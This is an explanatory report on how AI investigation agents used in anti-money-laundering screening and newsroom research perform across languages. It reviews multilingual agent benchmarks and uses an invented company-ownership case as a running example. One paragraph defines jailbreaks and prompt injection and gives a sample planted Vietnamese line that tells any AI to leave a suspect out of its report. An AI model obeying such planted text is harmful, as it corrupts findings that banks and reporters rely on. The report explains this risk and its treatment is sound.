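# Cross-lingual reliability of AI agents in high-stakes investigations

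## How an investigating agent works and where language enters

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task, uses tools such as web search, and acts over many steps before it reports back. Banks use agents to check customers against sanctions lists and to work out where a client's money came from. Newsrooms use them to search document collections too large for reporters to read. In both fields, much of the evidence is in languages other than English, but developers test agents almost entirely in English, as Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) observe in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*. An agent that handles an English company report well may do worse with a Chinese one, and readers may not notice because its answer is in equally fluent English.

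In July 2026 the Singapore bank OCBC (2026) announced that private bankers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Dubai had begun using HELIOS, an agentic platform that collects information on prospective customers, maps their networks of relationships and does much of the background check before a banker first approaches them. OCBC says opening an account takes 15 business days, against an industry median of about six weeks, and that its staff make the final decision. Its private-banking arm, Bank of Singapore (2025), had earlier introduced an agentic tool that drafts reports on the source of a client's wealth in one hour instead of ten days. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026). These are the banks' own figures, and they measure speed, not how often the agents are wrong in any language.

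The best-documented case in journalism is the Epstein Files Engine, an agent that The New York Times built to answer reporters' questions about some 3 million pages that the US Justice Department released in January 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* that more than 100 journalists asked it about 4,500 questions between February and mid-June, and that it contributed to at least 20 stories. By December, according to Nguyen (2026) in *AI isn't just a tool. It's a team sport*, an account from inside the Times, it had hundreds of users and had contributed to dozens of stories. Many of the agent's leads did not hold up when checked. The Times had told reporters to treat its output as fallible and to go back to the original documents. That rule is sound, but it works only if reporters can read those documents. Most English-speaking reporters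 would need a translator or a second machine to check a lead from a Vietnamese registry.

### The steps of an inquiry

*An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes the design of a complete agent. Adverse media screening, which is part of anti-money laundering (AML) compliance, means looking for public reports that tie a customer to crime. The agent starts from a name, sometimes with a date of birth, searches Google and takes the top ten results. A crawler downloads the pages and strips out menus and advertisements. The system then cuts the text into overlapping chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, so the system can find the passages most relevant to a question.

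The language model comes in at this point, giving each document three scores between 0 and 1: confidence that the document describes a person with the given name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. The last step feeds all the scores and their justifications back to the model, which returns one overall risk score and a written summary.

With Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-Mini, the average score ranged from 0.015 to 0.029 for prolific computer scientists, whom Chernakov and colleagues assumed to be innocent, and from 0.73 to 0.863 for people on the US sanctions list. But for the politicians in their test, they chose names available in Latin script so that English-language web search would work, and one of the interchangeable models that turn text into vectors is English-only. Taken literally, the first of the three scores also measures only whether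 a document is about somebody *called* Nguyen Van Hung, so a document about any namesake would pass.

Agents for other kinds of inquiry have different components but work in much the same order. They take a question, search, read, match names, weigh the evidence, and state a finding with some degree of confidence.

### Who controls Harbour Lotus?

Investigators, including journalists, often need to find out who is behind a company. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) is a collection of realistic scenarios for testing AI. Its financial-crime scenarios include tracing a company's "ultimate beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it. *Tips for Using AI as a Reporting Tool to Uncover Wrongdoing*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes a Norwegian project that lets reporters look up a fishing vessel, see who owns it and find the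 other companies that share its owners.

Take an invented case. A bank's compliance analyst asks an agent, in English, who controls Harbour Lotus Trading, a Singapore company that has applied for an account. Three documents matter:

- A Chinese corporate filing by the Xiamen firm that owns all of Harbour Lotus. The firm's majority shareholder is a woman named Lin Meihua. According to a footnote she holds the shares on behalf of (代持) a man named 阮文雄, with an address in Hai Phong, Vietnam.
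- A Vietnamese registry entry for a freight company at the same address. Its legal representative is Nguyễn Văn Hùng, born in 1968.
- A Malay court judgment from Kuala Lumpur, convicting a Nguyen Van Hung, born in 1981, of defrauding several firms, Harbour Lotus among them.

阮文雄 is how Nguyễn Văn Hùng would be written in Chinese. This and the shared address make it likely that the same man appears in the first two documents and controls Harbour Lotus through Lin. The convicted man is someone else. His birth year is different, and the court typed his name without Vietnamese diacritics, so it could be Hùng, Hưng or another name.

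| Step | What the agent should do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Take the question | Plan to look for shareholders, then for anyone behind them | It stops at the registered owner |
| Search | Look for the company and each new name, in every relevant language | It searches in English and never gets the Chinese filing |
| Read | Extract owners, roles and the court's verdict | It passes over the footnote and reports Lin as the owner |
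| Match names | Compare 阮文雄, Nguyễn Văn Hùng and Nguyen Van Hung | It spells the first in the Mandarin way, Ruan Wenxiong, and finds no link to Vietnam |
| Weigh the evidence | Set the address and the birth years against the similar names | It lets the identical spelling win and pins the fraud on Hùng |
| State a finding | Name Hùng as the probable controller, with its sources and its doubts | It reports near-certainty for a chain with one weak link |

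A failure early in the chain is hard to repair later. Banks have long known this from sanctions screening, which *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes. An automatic name search raises alerts, a first analyst clears those where the date of birth or the name plainly differs, and the rest go to an investigator. If the search misses a listed person, it raises no alert, so neither the analyst nor a model doing the analyst's job sees the case. Similarly, a careful reviewer of the Harbour Lotus report cannot notice a footnote in a filing that the agent never retrieved.

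### What a missed link or a false accusation costs

The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 after the bank failed to identify a customer as a sanctioned person. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) reports that the bank's automated screening did not recognise a spelling variant of the person's name. The system was conventional software, not an AI agent, but the failure arose from language. The customer's passport and the British sanctions list used different transliterations of a Cyrillic name, according to *United Kingdom*, a note on the case by the law firm Duane Morris. The bank opened the account in February 2023, and 24 transactions worth more than £77,000 went through before the end of the month.

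The opposite error, treating two people as one, can harm someone who may never learn of it. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who share a name but have different fathers and different national identity numbers. A rule-based matching program in production use scored the pair at 0.98, a near-certain match. If one of them had been an ordinary bank customer, a score like that could have led the bank to close his account, and publishing the same confusion in a newspaper would be libel.

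Which error is worse depends on who is investigating. At a bank's first review, flagging an innocent customer takes some staff time, while clearing a sanctioned one puts the bank in breach of the law. Huyut calls these consequences very unequal, and they push banks towards flagging too many customers. A newsroom has reason to prefer missing a story to printing a false one, which does more harm. From July 2027, EU law gives customers some protection. A decision to accept, refuse or keep a customer may result from an AI system only if the decision is "subject to meaningful human intervention", and the customer can ask for an explanation and contest the decision.

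Such failures can be measured by accuracy, recall and calibration. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right. *Recall* is the share of the relevant items that a system finds, so if the Harbour Lotus inquiry needs three documents and the search returns two of them, the search's recall is two thirds. *Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about eight in ten are correct. A bank that accepts high-confidence answers without review needs the system to be well calibrated on Malay documents as well as English ones.

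Two further terms describe deliberate manipulation. A *jailbreak* is a request that a user words to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as helping to hide the owner of a sanctioned ship. A *prompt injection* comes from a third party, who places instructions in a document or web page in the hope that an agent will follow them. For example, someone with an interest in Harbour Lotus might add a line of Vietnamese to a web page telling any AI system to leave Hùng out of its report.

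### Question language and source language

In the Harbour Lotus inquiry, the analyst asks questions in English (the *question language*), and the evidence is written in Chinese, Vietnamese and Malay (the *source languages*). Published tests often use a different arrangement of question and source languages, and a score from one arrangement does not carry over to the other.

Translated exam questions vary only the question language, because the model answers from memory and has no document to read. According to Caciolai and colleagues, the multilingual testing that frontier agents get is mostly of this kind. Their own benchmark places an agent in a simulated phone with e-mail, a calendar and other apps, and translates the user's request, the contents of the apps and the expected answers together into ten languages. This is a reasonable model of a Chinese user with a Chinese phone, but a weaker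 one of an English-speaking analyst with a Chinese filing, because a lower score could come from misunderstanding the request, misreading the material, or both.

In an informal experiment described in *Three AI Agents, Two Countries, and One Very Uneven World Wide Web*, Pakzad (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT 6.1 Sol and Meta's Muse fill the gaps in a World Bank database on government purchasing, in English for the United States and in Farsi for Iran. For the American half, Claude asked permission to open nine sites, all run by the US government. For the Iranian half it also asked nine times, mostly for Iranian domains but also for Persian Wikipedia. The question language, the source language, the country and the kind of source available all differed at once, so a weaker Iranian profile would not by itself show that the model was at fault. Pakzad wanted to follow the work from planning to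 the choice of sources rather than grade the final spreadsheet, and an investigating agent's failures of the kind listed in the table above would appear during those steps.

To separate the effect of the question's language from that of the documents' language, a tester can ask the same question in English and in Chinese, and run each version over English documents and over faithful Chinese translations of them. The combination that matters most to an English-speaking bank is an English question over Chinese documents. Relying only on English sources is a poor alternative. GIJN advises reporters covering China to prefer Chinese-language sources because the English versions of government websites and corporate announcements frequently omit critical details. Those details could easily include a footnote on who really holds a company's shares.

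### Why a model can do worse in one language than in another

The most familiar cause is the amount of training text. A language model learns from examples, and the web holds far more English than any other language. A model has been trained on many thousands of English shareholder disclosures and court rulings, but perhaps only a few in a smaller language. The leading laboratories do not publish the language mix of their training text, so outsiders can only estimate the size of the imbalance in current models.

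Another cause is that models read text as tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary that a program builds by merging the most frequent sequences in a large sample. A common English word is usually one token. Text that was rarer in the sample breaks into more and smaller pieces, in the worst case single bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, the letter *e* takes one byte and the Vietnamese *ễ* takes three. Newer vocabularies are larger and have narrowed the difference, but where it remains, it affects how documents are divided. Chernakov and colleagues, for example, cut documents into chunks of 500 or 1,000 tokens. If a language needs more tokens for the same content, each chunk holds less of the document, and a footnote is more likely to end up in a different chunk from the shareholder it qualifies.

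Training tends to give sentences that mean the same thing in different languages similar representations inside the model, which is why a model can answer an English question from a Chinese filing. In a model trained mainly on English, English shapes much of this shared representation, and the fit is likely to be worst for terms with no everyday English counterpart. One such term is 代持 in the Harbour Lotus footnote, which means holding something on another person's behalf. A model that treats it as plain "hold" mistakes a nominee for the owner.

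Some of the difficulty comes from the languages themselves. Linguists who examined failed runs for Caciolai and colleagues traced the most consequential cases of agents doing too much to missing articles and plural markings in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian. For example, the Chinese 取消会议 can mean either "cancel the meeting" or "cancel the meetings". More training text does not restore a plural that the writer never marked, so the agent has to work out the meaning from context or ask.

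### Chinese, Vietnamese and Malay

Chinese has the most training text of the three, and several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. It is written without spaces between words, using several thousand characters, which are simplified on the mainland and traditional in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Names become a problem for investigators when they are written in another script. The surname 阮 becomes Ruan in Mandarin, often Yuen in Hong Kong, and Nguyễn if its bearer is Vietnamese, and an investigator can't tell from the characters which spelling a given person uses.

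Vietnamese uses Latin letters, with extra marks for vowels and for five of its six tones. These marks distinguish words and names, but foreign databases often drop them, so Hùng and Hưng both become Hung. Even when the marks are kept, a letter such as *ễ* can be stored as one character or as an *e* followed by two separate marks. The two versions look the same on a screen, but a program that compares them byte by byte won't match them unless someone has first converted them to the same form.

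Malay has much less text on the web than Chinese or Vietnamese, although its plain Latin letters and lack of tones make it look the easiest for a model trained on English. A good deal of what a model can do in Malay probably comes from Indonesian, a close relative with far more speakers. This mostly helps, but some words have different meanings in the two languages. For example, *pejabat* is an office in Malay and an official in Indonesian. If the Kuala Lumpur judgment gives the *pejabat berdaftar* of Harbour Lotus, the phrase means the company's registered office. An agent that reads it as Indonesian will look for a registered official, and may report a person where the court recorded an address.

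## What tests of knowledge and multi-step work show

Developers usually measure a model's command of languages other than English with translated exam questions. Most of these come from MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in English on 57 school, university and professional subjects. For MMMLU, OpenAI had human translators put the set into 14 languages, including Chinese and Indonesian but not Malay or Vietnamese. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, including Malay and Vietnamese. MMLU-ProX has harder questions, with up to ten options, in 29 languages.

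When developers publish multilingual results, they put them in a model's system card, the document that describes a company's tests of a new release. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has none, as Caciolai and colleagues point out. A single average over many languages is not much more useful. If a model's score in one of MMMLU's 14 languages dropped by 14 points, the average would drop by only one. A bank with Indonesian documents therefore needs the Indonesian score. MMMLU doesn't include Malay, so it provides no direct evidence for a bank with Malay documents.

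### What a small gap on exam questions means

Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly in English and 88% of the same questions in Chinese. Because the questions are equally hard in both languages, the similar scores are real evidence that the model can read a short Chinese text and connect it with what it knows, even if it learned most of that from English sources. A much larger gap would be a good reason not to use the model on Chinese documents.

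A small gap is much weaker evidence that the model can conduct an inquiry in Chinese. An exam question is a few lines long and includes the right answer among its choices. A model that picks the correct meaning of 代持 from four options may still miss the word in a footnote to a forty-page filing, where nothing marks it as important.

Small differences in accuracy also compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time in English and 96% in Chinese, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 20-step task 67% of the time in English and 44% in Chinese. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents notice and repair some mistakes and their errors are not independent. But a two-point gap on single questions can still mean a large gap on long tasks.

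Native tests also avoid the American slant of translated MMLU, which favours subjects such as US history and law. MalayMMLU has questions on Malaysian school subjects, and VMLU is a Vietnamese counterpart. SEA-HELM tests language skills, cultural knowledge and safety in Southeast Asian languages. These tests can expose ignorance of local institutions that a translated American exam would miss. However, they have no matching English version, so a score of 75% on MalayMMLU does not show how a model's performance in Malay compares with its performance in English. According to *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), most such tests also check fixed answers and involve no tools.

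### Phone tasks in eleven languages

Three benchmarks from the summer of 2026 test longer work. Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark covers customer service, *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers office paperwork, and OmnilingualGAIA2, by Caciolai and colleagues at Meta, uses a simulated phone. As in an investigation, the tasks involve a long series of steps in which an early mistake can spoil the result. But none of them is an investigation, because the agent already has the records it needs, or tools that look them up, and never has to find a filing on the open web or decide whether two men with similar names are the same person.

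Each OmnilingualGAIA2 scenario is a request from the phone's invented owner. The scenarios cover four abilities, with 160 scenarios for each:

- *Search* means finding information stored in the phone.
- *Execution* means carrying out a series of changes, such as saving some flats and then e-mailing a broker.
- *Adaptability* means adjusting when something changes partway through.
- *Ambiguity* means noticing that a request has more than one reading, and asking.

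A program checks every change the agent made against a list of required changes. Where a change includes free text, such as the body of an e-mail, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B judges whether the text is acceptable.

An open Google model, Gemma 4 31B, translated the scenarios into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Hindi, Japanese, Mandarin and Indonesian. Malay and Vietnamese were not included, and Indonesian is the closest available substitute for Malay. To keep the tasks solvable, the translation program used a shared list of terms, so that a calendar event had the same name in the request as in the calendar. The team also checked whether the judge became less reliable after translation. Its agreement with human graders was 0.97 in both English and Mandarin and 0.89 in Indonesian, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

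All seven models did worse outside English. Claude Opus 4.7's pass@3, the share of scenarios it solved in at least one of three attempts, fell from 82.7% in English to an average of 73.6% in the other ten languages. GPT-5.4's fell from 68.4% to 58.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 62.2% to 53.4%. The four open models lost 11.9 to 18.4 points. The Mandarin and Indonesian figures below are averages over the four abilities.

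| Model | English | Ten other languages | Mandarin | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 54.1 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 52.5 | 52.8 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 both scored several points lower in Mandarin than in Indonesian, although the web has far more Chinese text, so the amount of training text cannot be the whole explanation. The differences between the two languages for Gemini and Kimi are too small to mean much. Mandarin, Japanese and Hindi were the weakest languages overall, and all three use non-Latin scripts.

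### One attempt or three

Claude Opus 4.7's gap of 9.1 points is its gap on the best of three attempts. On a single attempt the gap is 14.0 points, and if all three attempts must succeed it is 17.5. The three figures come from the same runs. They differ because an agent can fail a scenario every time or only some of the time, which becomes clear if the scenarios are sorted by how often Claude solved them:

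| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | Ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on all three attempts | 57.4% | 39.9% |
| Solved on one or two attempts | 25.3% | 33.7% |
| Never solved | 17.3% | 26.4% |

The share of scenarios that Claude solved on all three attempts was 17.5 percentage points lower in the other languages. About half of that drop (9.1 points) came from scenarios that Claude no longer solved on any attempt, and pass@3 reflects only this part. The other 8.4 points came from scenarios that Claude still solved on one or two attempts, which pass@3 counts as full successes.

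An analyst who runs an inquiry once should therefore look at the single-attempt figures, which are about 71% in English and 57% in the other languages. Running the agent three times would help, but less than pass@3 implies, because the benchmark's checking program has the right answer and can pick out the one good attempt. Suppose three reports on Harbour Lotus came back, two wrongly naming Lin Meihua as the owner and one correctly naming Nguyễn Văn Hùng. The analyst would not know which to believe, and a majority vote would choose Lin. The disagreement would at least be a reason to go back to the filings, but the analyst would not have that warning if all three reports named Lin.

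Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller gap, 7.7 points on one attempt and 8.8 on the best of three. But on a single attempt, Claude solved more of the scenarios in Mandarin (about 56%) than Gemini did in English (about 43%). A model that is mediocre in every language can have a small gap, so anyone choosing between models needs the score in the language of the documents as well as the gap.

### Where the agents went wrong

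Caciolai and colleagues sorted failed runs by the first check each one failed. For Claude Opus 4.7, the share of runs with the wrong number of actions rose by 10.6 percentage points outside English, and the share with an unacceptable written reply rose by 6.2. Failures on quantities, such as a wrong count of retrieved e-mails, rose by only 0.04 points. GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 showed the same pattern. In languages such as Mandarin, the agents could still count, but they were worse at taking exactly the steps the task needed and at telling the user what they had found.

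A run that failed on the number of actions may also have contained wrong figures, which would not be recorded under this way of sorting. Some of the wrong action counts were also harmless. In one scenario, the agent had to save 13 apartments, work out their average price and e-mail a broker. An Indonesian run ended with everything in the right state but failed because the agent had saved one apartment twice.

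Claude tended to stop early when it failed. In the scenarios it solved in English but failed in another language, it made on average 11 fewer tool calls than in English. Where it kept its English result, it made slightly more. In the Harbour Lotus inquiry, an agent that stopped early would report the registered shareholder without looking for anyone behind her. GPT-5.4 made about 22% more calls in other languages than in English, but the extra calls had no clear relation to success, so a long activity log is poor evidence that an agent has been thorough.

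### The deleted contacts

In one scenario, the user asks, "Delete my contact from the US", but the phone holds two American contacts. In English, Claude noticed the mismatch on all three attempts and asked which contact to delete. In Mandarin it deleted both on every attempt, and it did the same in Indonesian and Japanese.

The translated requests did not specify whether the user meant one contact or both, just as 取消会议 can mean cancelling one meeting or several. In English, the singular was a sign to Claude that something was wrong, but the translation removed that sign. If the request was read as plural, deleting both contacts was what the user wanted.

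Caciolai and colleagues classified this as a translation defect because the translated request had lost the feature that the right answer depended on. That is defensible, but so is the view that the translation was not defective. A native speaker could easily have written the same Chinese sentence, and a careful human assistant who found two matches would probably ask before deleting either. Agents that work in Chinese have to cope with sentences that Chinese speakers normally write. An investigator faces the same difficulty when a filing mentions 股东, which can mean one shareholder or several.

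### How much of the gap is the model's fault

The classification affects the estimate of what caused the gap. For Claude Opus 4.7, the only model analysed this way, Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. If those shares are applied to the single-attempt gap of 14 points, the model would account for roughly eight points.

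An AI agent classified the failures by comparing each failed run with a successful English run of the same scenario and checking the translated task, the actions and the judge's reasons. The team sampled two groups of failures separately. Where Claude never solved the translated scenario, 59% of the failures were due to translation. Where it solved the scenario on some attempts, 75% were due to the model. This is expected because a badly translated task tends to fail every time. A study of only the complete failures would therefore have attributed most of the gap to translation. Linguists later reviewed 140 of the classifications and agreed with 91% of them, but with only 68% of those in Japanese.

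The 55% could be too high or too low. The rules assigned a failure to translation whenever a translation defect led the model into a mistake, so cases like the deleted contacts lower the model's share. The rules also counted duplicate saves like the one in the Indonesian run as mistakes by the model, even if the result was right, which raises its share. The estimates for single languages are much less certain. The model's share was 46% in Mandarin (95% confidence interval 29% to 64%) and 47% in Indonesian (32% to 63%).

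The team also estimates that translation made only 6.4% of the translated scenarios unsolvable. That is reassuring about the benchmark as a whole, but the estimate excludes translations that made a task harder without making it impossible. The team attributes 12% of the failures in scenarios that Claude solved on some attempts to such defects.

Claude was clearly responsible for some failures. It often searched for only one written form of a name or other item, for example in Chinese characters when the phone's data had it in Latin letters. In many of these cases, its reasoning had mentioned both forms. Caciolai and colleagues found 88 script-related failures in 939 Mandarin, Hindi and Japanese scenarios. The agent was entirely at fault in 35 of them and handled an inconsistency in the data badly in the other 53. They estimate that this carelessness lowered Claude's pass@3 in these languages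 by about two points, roughly half of the gap with languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. They also expect real data to be at least as inconsistent. An agent with this habit might well search a Vietnamese registry for 阮文雄, get no results and conclude that the person isn't listed.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

All of these models are now out of date. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as better at long-horizon knowledge work, and the company's Fable models are stronger still. Newer models will very likely score higher in Mandarin than Opus 4.7 did, but that alone would not show that the gap has narrowed.

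Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the strongest model had a higher average single-attempt score in English than the weakest (31.6% versus 17.8%), but also a larger gap between English and the other languages (12.7 points versus 8.1). Caciolai and colleagues conclude that using a larger model from the same family does not close the gap by itself.

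In relative terms, however, the gap narrowed. The weakest model kept about 54% of its English score in the other languages, and the strongest kept about 60%. The scores are also very low, and a model that solves few scenarios in English can lose only a few in other languages. The Qwen results therefore show that all languages improved with scale and that English gained the most points, but they are limited evidence of what happens when a model gets close to 100% in English, where the gap has to shrink if the other languages keep improving.

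Giving a model more time to reason did not narrow the language gap much either. The team ran Claude Opus 4.7 at its two highest tested effort settings in Italian, Japanese and Turkish, and the average pass@3 gap was 9.2 points at the lower setting and 7.8 at the higher. Most of the remaining loss was in execution, search and ambiguity. The gap on execution tasks in Japanese was still 18.9 points, though the gap in adaptability had disappeared. A bank that pays for the highest setting should get somewhat better results in every language, but the results are unlikely to be equal across languages.

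### Translating one part at a time

A score on a fully translated task does not show which part of the translation made the task harder. MAPS, an earlier multilingual benchmark for agents, translated only the instructions. For SEATauBench, Nguyen and colleagues translated different parts of the same tasks separately. The tasks come from τ²-Bench, in which an agent works in customer service for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up records, and has to follow the company's written rules. SEATauBench covers Vietnamese, Mandarin, Indonesian, Thai and Filipino. The team left out Malay because they had too few native speakers to review the translations.

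The scores below are the average share of single attempts that ended in the right result. The models were GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5.

| What the agent saw in the other language | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| Descriptions of the tools | 0.55 |
| Conversation, tools, company rules and records | 0.51 |

Translating only the conversation made almost no difference to agents' scores. Translating everything lowered them by 11 points on average, although the drop varied by language. With everything translated, agents scored 0.58 in Mandarin, 0.52 in Vietnamese and 0.45 in Thai.

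The score for translated tool descriptions is probably misleading because it averages two models, while the other scores average three. If the missing model was Kimi-K2.5, which did best in English, then the other two also averaged only about 0.56 in English, and translating the tool descriptions barely lowered their score. Kimi's separate results also suggest that translation does little harm. It scored 0.73 on airline tasks with Vietnamese tool descriptions and 0.71 with English ones. The corresponding scores were 0.66 and 0.56 on retail, and 0.97 and 1.00 on telephone services.

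Most of the drop in performance therefore seems to come from translating the rules and records, or from having everything in the other language at once. The clearest case is Qwen3-235B on the retail tasks, where it scored 0.58 in English and 0.56 when the customer wrote in Vietnamese but the records stayed in English. When the rules and records were also in Vietnamese, its score fell to 0.29. In Mandarin, it scored 0.59 with English records and 0.27 with everything translated. This is a problem for investigators because the records are the part of an inquiry that they cannot choose to have in English.

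However, Nguyen and colleagues found that 820 of the 2,978 order items in the translated Vietnamese shop data had a different product name from the one in the catalogue. They corrected this in a later release, but the published scores come from the uncorrected version. An agent looking for an ordered product in the catalogue could have failed for that reason alone. The mismatches are unlikely to be the main explanation, because the Filipino data had only 140 of them and Qwen's retail score in Filipino was 0.26, no better than in Vietnamese.

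Native speakers also reviewed 167 of the Vietnamese translations and found one serious error and 24 minor ones. In two airline tasks, for example, the "agent" handling the customer was translated as *đại lý*, which usually means a travel agency. The simulated customers made serious errors in 21% of English conversations and in 23% to 31% of fully translated ones, so their errors, rather than the agent's, caused some of the lost points.

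When Nguyen and colleagues had a model judge classify GPT-5-mini's mistakes, the most common were leaving out a required action and breaking one of the company's rules. Each occurred about six times per 100 turns in the fully translated tasks. Wrong values passed to a tool occurred less than once per 100 turns. As in the Meta benchmark, agents working in another language could still operate their tools but were worse at completing everything the task required.

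English scores were a good guide to which agents would do well in other languages. Across nine combinations of model and type of task, the correlation between English and Vietnamese scores was 0.90. English results were a poorer guide to how reliably an agent repeated its successes, where the correlation with English ranged from 0.88 for Mandarin to 0.49 for Thai. A bank could reasonably use English results to draw up a shortlist, but it would have to run the shortlisted agents several times in the languages it needs.

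No English-speaking customer asked about Vietnamese records in any of these settings, so SEATauBench, like OmnilingualGAIA2, leaves out the combination that matters most to an English-speaking analyst.

### Several languages in one task

Li and colleagues' PolyWorkBench mixes languages within a task. Its 67 office tasks include contract reviews and checks of factual claims, and the average task comes with 3.4 files in 2.3 languages. An agent might get instructions in Korean, machine logs in Chinese and operating procedures in English. Scripts check the finished document for the required structure and values, and give partial credit.

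The best result came from Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and memory and runs it step by step). It scored 0.92 on tasks mainly in English, 0.97 on those mainly in Chinese and 0.96 on those mainly in Vietnamese. These scores do not show that Claude works better in Chinese, because the tasks differ between languages and there are few of them. For example, 28 of the 30 combinations of model and harness failed one English pricing task, which lowers the English scores. Li and colleagues think that the Chinese and Vietnamese tasks may simply be easier to grade. For the same reasons, the scores do not support their broader claim that agents do substantially worse on multilingual work than on work in one language.

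On the same Vietnamese tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 in a harness called Hermes and 0.48 in one called OpenClaw. There were so few tasks that one or two bad failures could account for much of the difference. Still, the gap is large enough that testing a model in one harness may not predict how it will perform in another, so a bank should test the whole system it plans to use.

Li and colleagues describe two ways in which agents failed. In some runs, the agent misread a figure or a name in the source language and never recovered. In others, it read the source correctly, but its writing in the target language drifted from the source's meaning over many steps that each looked plausible. This drift is harder to catch. For example, an agent could translate the footnote about Lin Meihua correctly in its notes, shorten "holds the shares on behalf of" to "holds the shares" in a summary, and name her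 as the owner in its report. A reviewer who checked only the notes would find no translation error.

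## Finding evidence written in another language

An agent investigating Harbour Lotus, unlike the agents in those tests, has to find the Chinese filing among many other documents. The most detailed test of this kind suggests that agents lose more accuracy when searching for foreign-language evidence than when reading it.

An agent searches a collection through a retriever, the component that returns documents matching a query. The agent reads the results and then writes another query, often dozens of times.

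### Matching words and matching meanings

BM25, the standard word-matching method, scores a document by adding up points for each query word it contains. Rare words count for more than common ones, repetitions add a little extra, and a match in a short document counts for more than in a long one. A Chinese filing that uses 股东 for "shareholders" and gives the company's name in characters would score zero for the query "Harbour Lotus shareholders", however relevant it is. Only strings that look the same in both languages can match, such as numbers, web addresses and names left in Latin letters.

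The main alternative is to have an embedding model convert the query and the documents into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Developers train multilingual embedding models on texts that mean the same thing in different languages, so that 股东 and "shareholder" have similar vectors. The vectors usually still keep some trace of the language, and an English page on a similar topic can be closer to an English query than the Chinese page with the answer. A single vector for a whole passage also represents details like an unfamiliar name imprecisely, and such a detail may be what an investigator is looking for.

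### English questions, translated evidence

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested English questions on foreign-language documents, the combination that matters most to an English-speaking analyst. Its benchmark, XBCP, builds on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions that take many searches to answer. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, in which people have marked the evidence for each question. With a fixed collection, testers can change one thing at a time, which they can't do on the live web.

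For XBCP, GPT-5.4 translated the evidence, about six documents per question, into 11 languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The questions, the expected answers, and the irrelevant and misleading documents around the evidence stayed in English. In one version of the test, the team scattered the evidence at random across these languages and English. In the other, all the evidence for a question is in one language, with about 70 questions for each language, including English.

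The table gives results for four agents using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best overall of the five retrievers. Evidence recall is the share of the marked documents that the retriever returned at some point in the agent's search. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Accuracy, all evidence in English | Accuracy, evidence spread over 12 languages | Accuracy, one language per question | Recall, all evidence in English | Recall, one language per question |
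|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 72.8 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 38.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 48.2 | 28.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell 22 points when the evidence for each question was in one language, and the weaker agents lost more than half of their correct answers. These figures slightly understate the losses because they include the 70 questions whose evidence stayed in English. Without those questions, DeepSeek's accuracy was about 40%.

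DeepSeek did better when the evidence was spread over 12 languages than when all the evidence for a question was in one language, such as Japanese. This may be because spreading the evidence usually put some of it in an easier language. The other three agents scored about the same in both versions.

The agents searched more when the evidence was in other languages, but this did not make up for the loss. DeepSeek averaged 34.9 searches per question, up from 28.5. DeepSeek's calibration error, the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, rose from 11.9% to 19.4%. GPT-OSS-120B's calibration error rose from 42.5% to 57.5%. Since only 15% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were right, an error this large must come mainly from overconfidence.

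### Why the choice of retriever matters so much

With BM25, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 45.1% when the evidence was in English to 17.5% when it was translated into one language per question. Its evidence recall was 3.4% in Chinese and 0.7% in Korean, but 24.8% in Yoruba, which has far less text on the web than either. This is probably because Yoruba uses Latin letters, so many names in a translated document still match an English query, while a Chinese translation writes them in Chinese characters.

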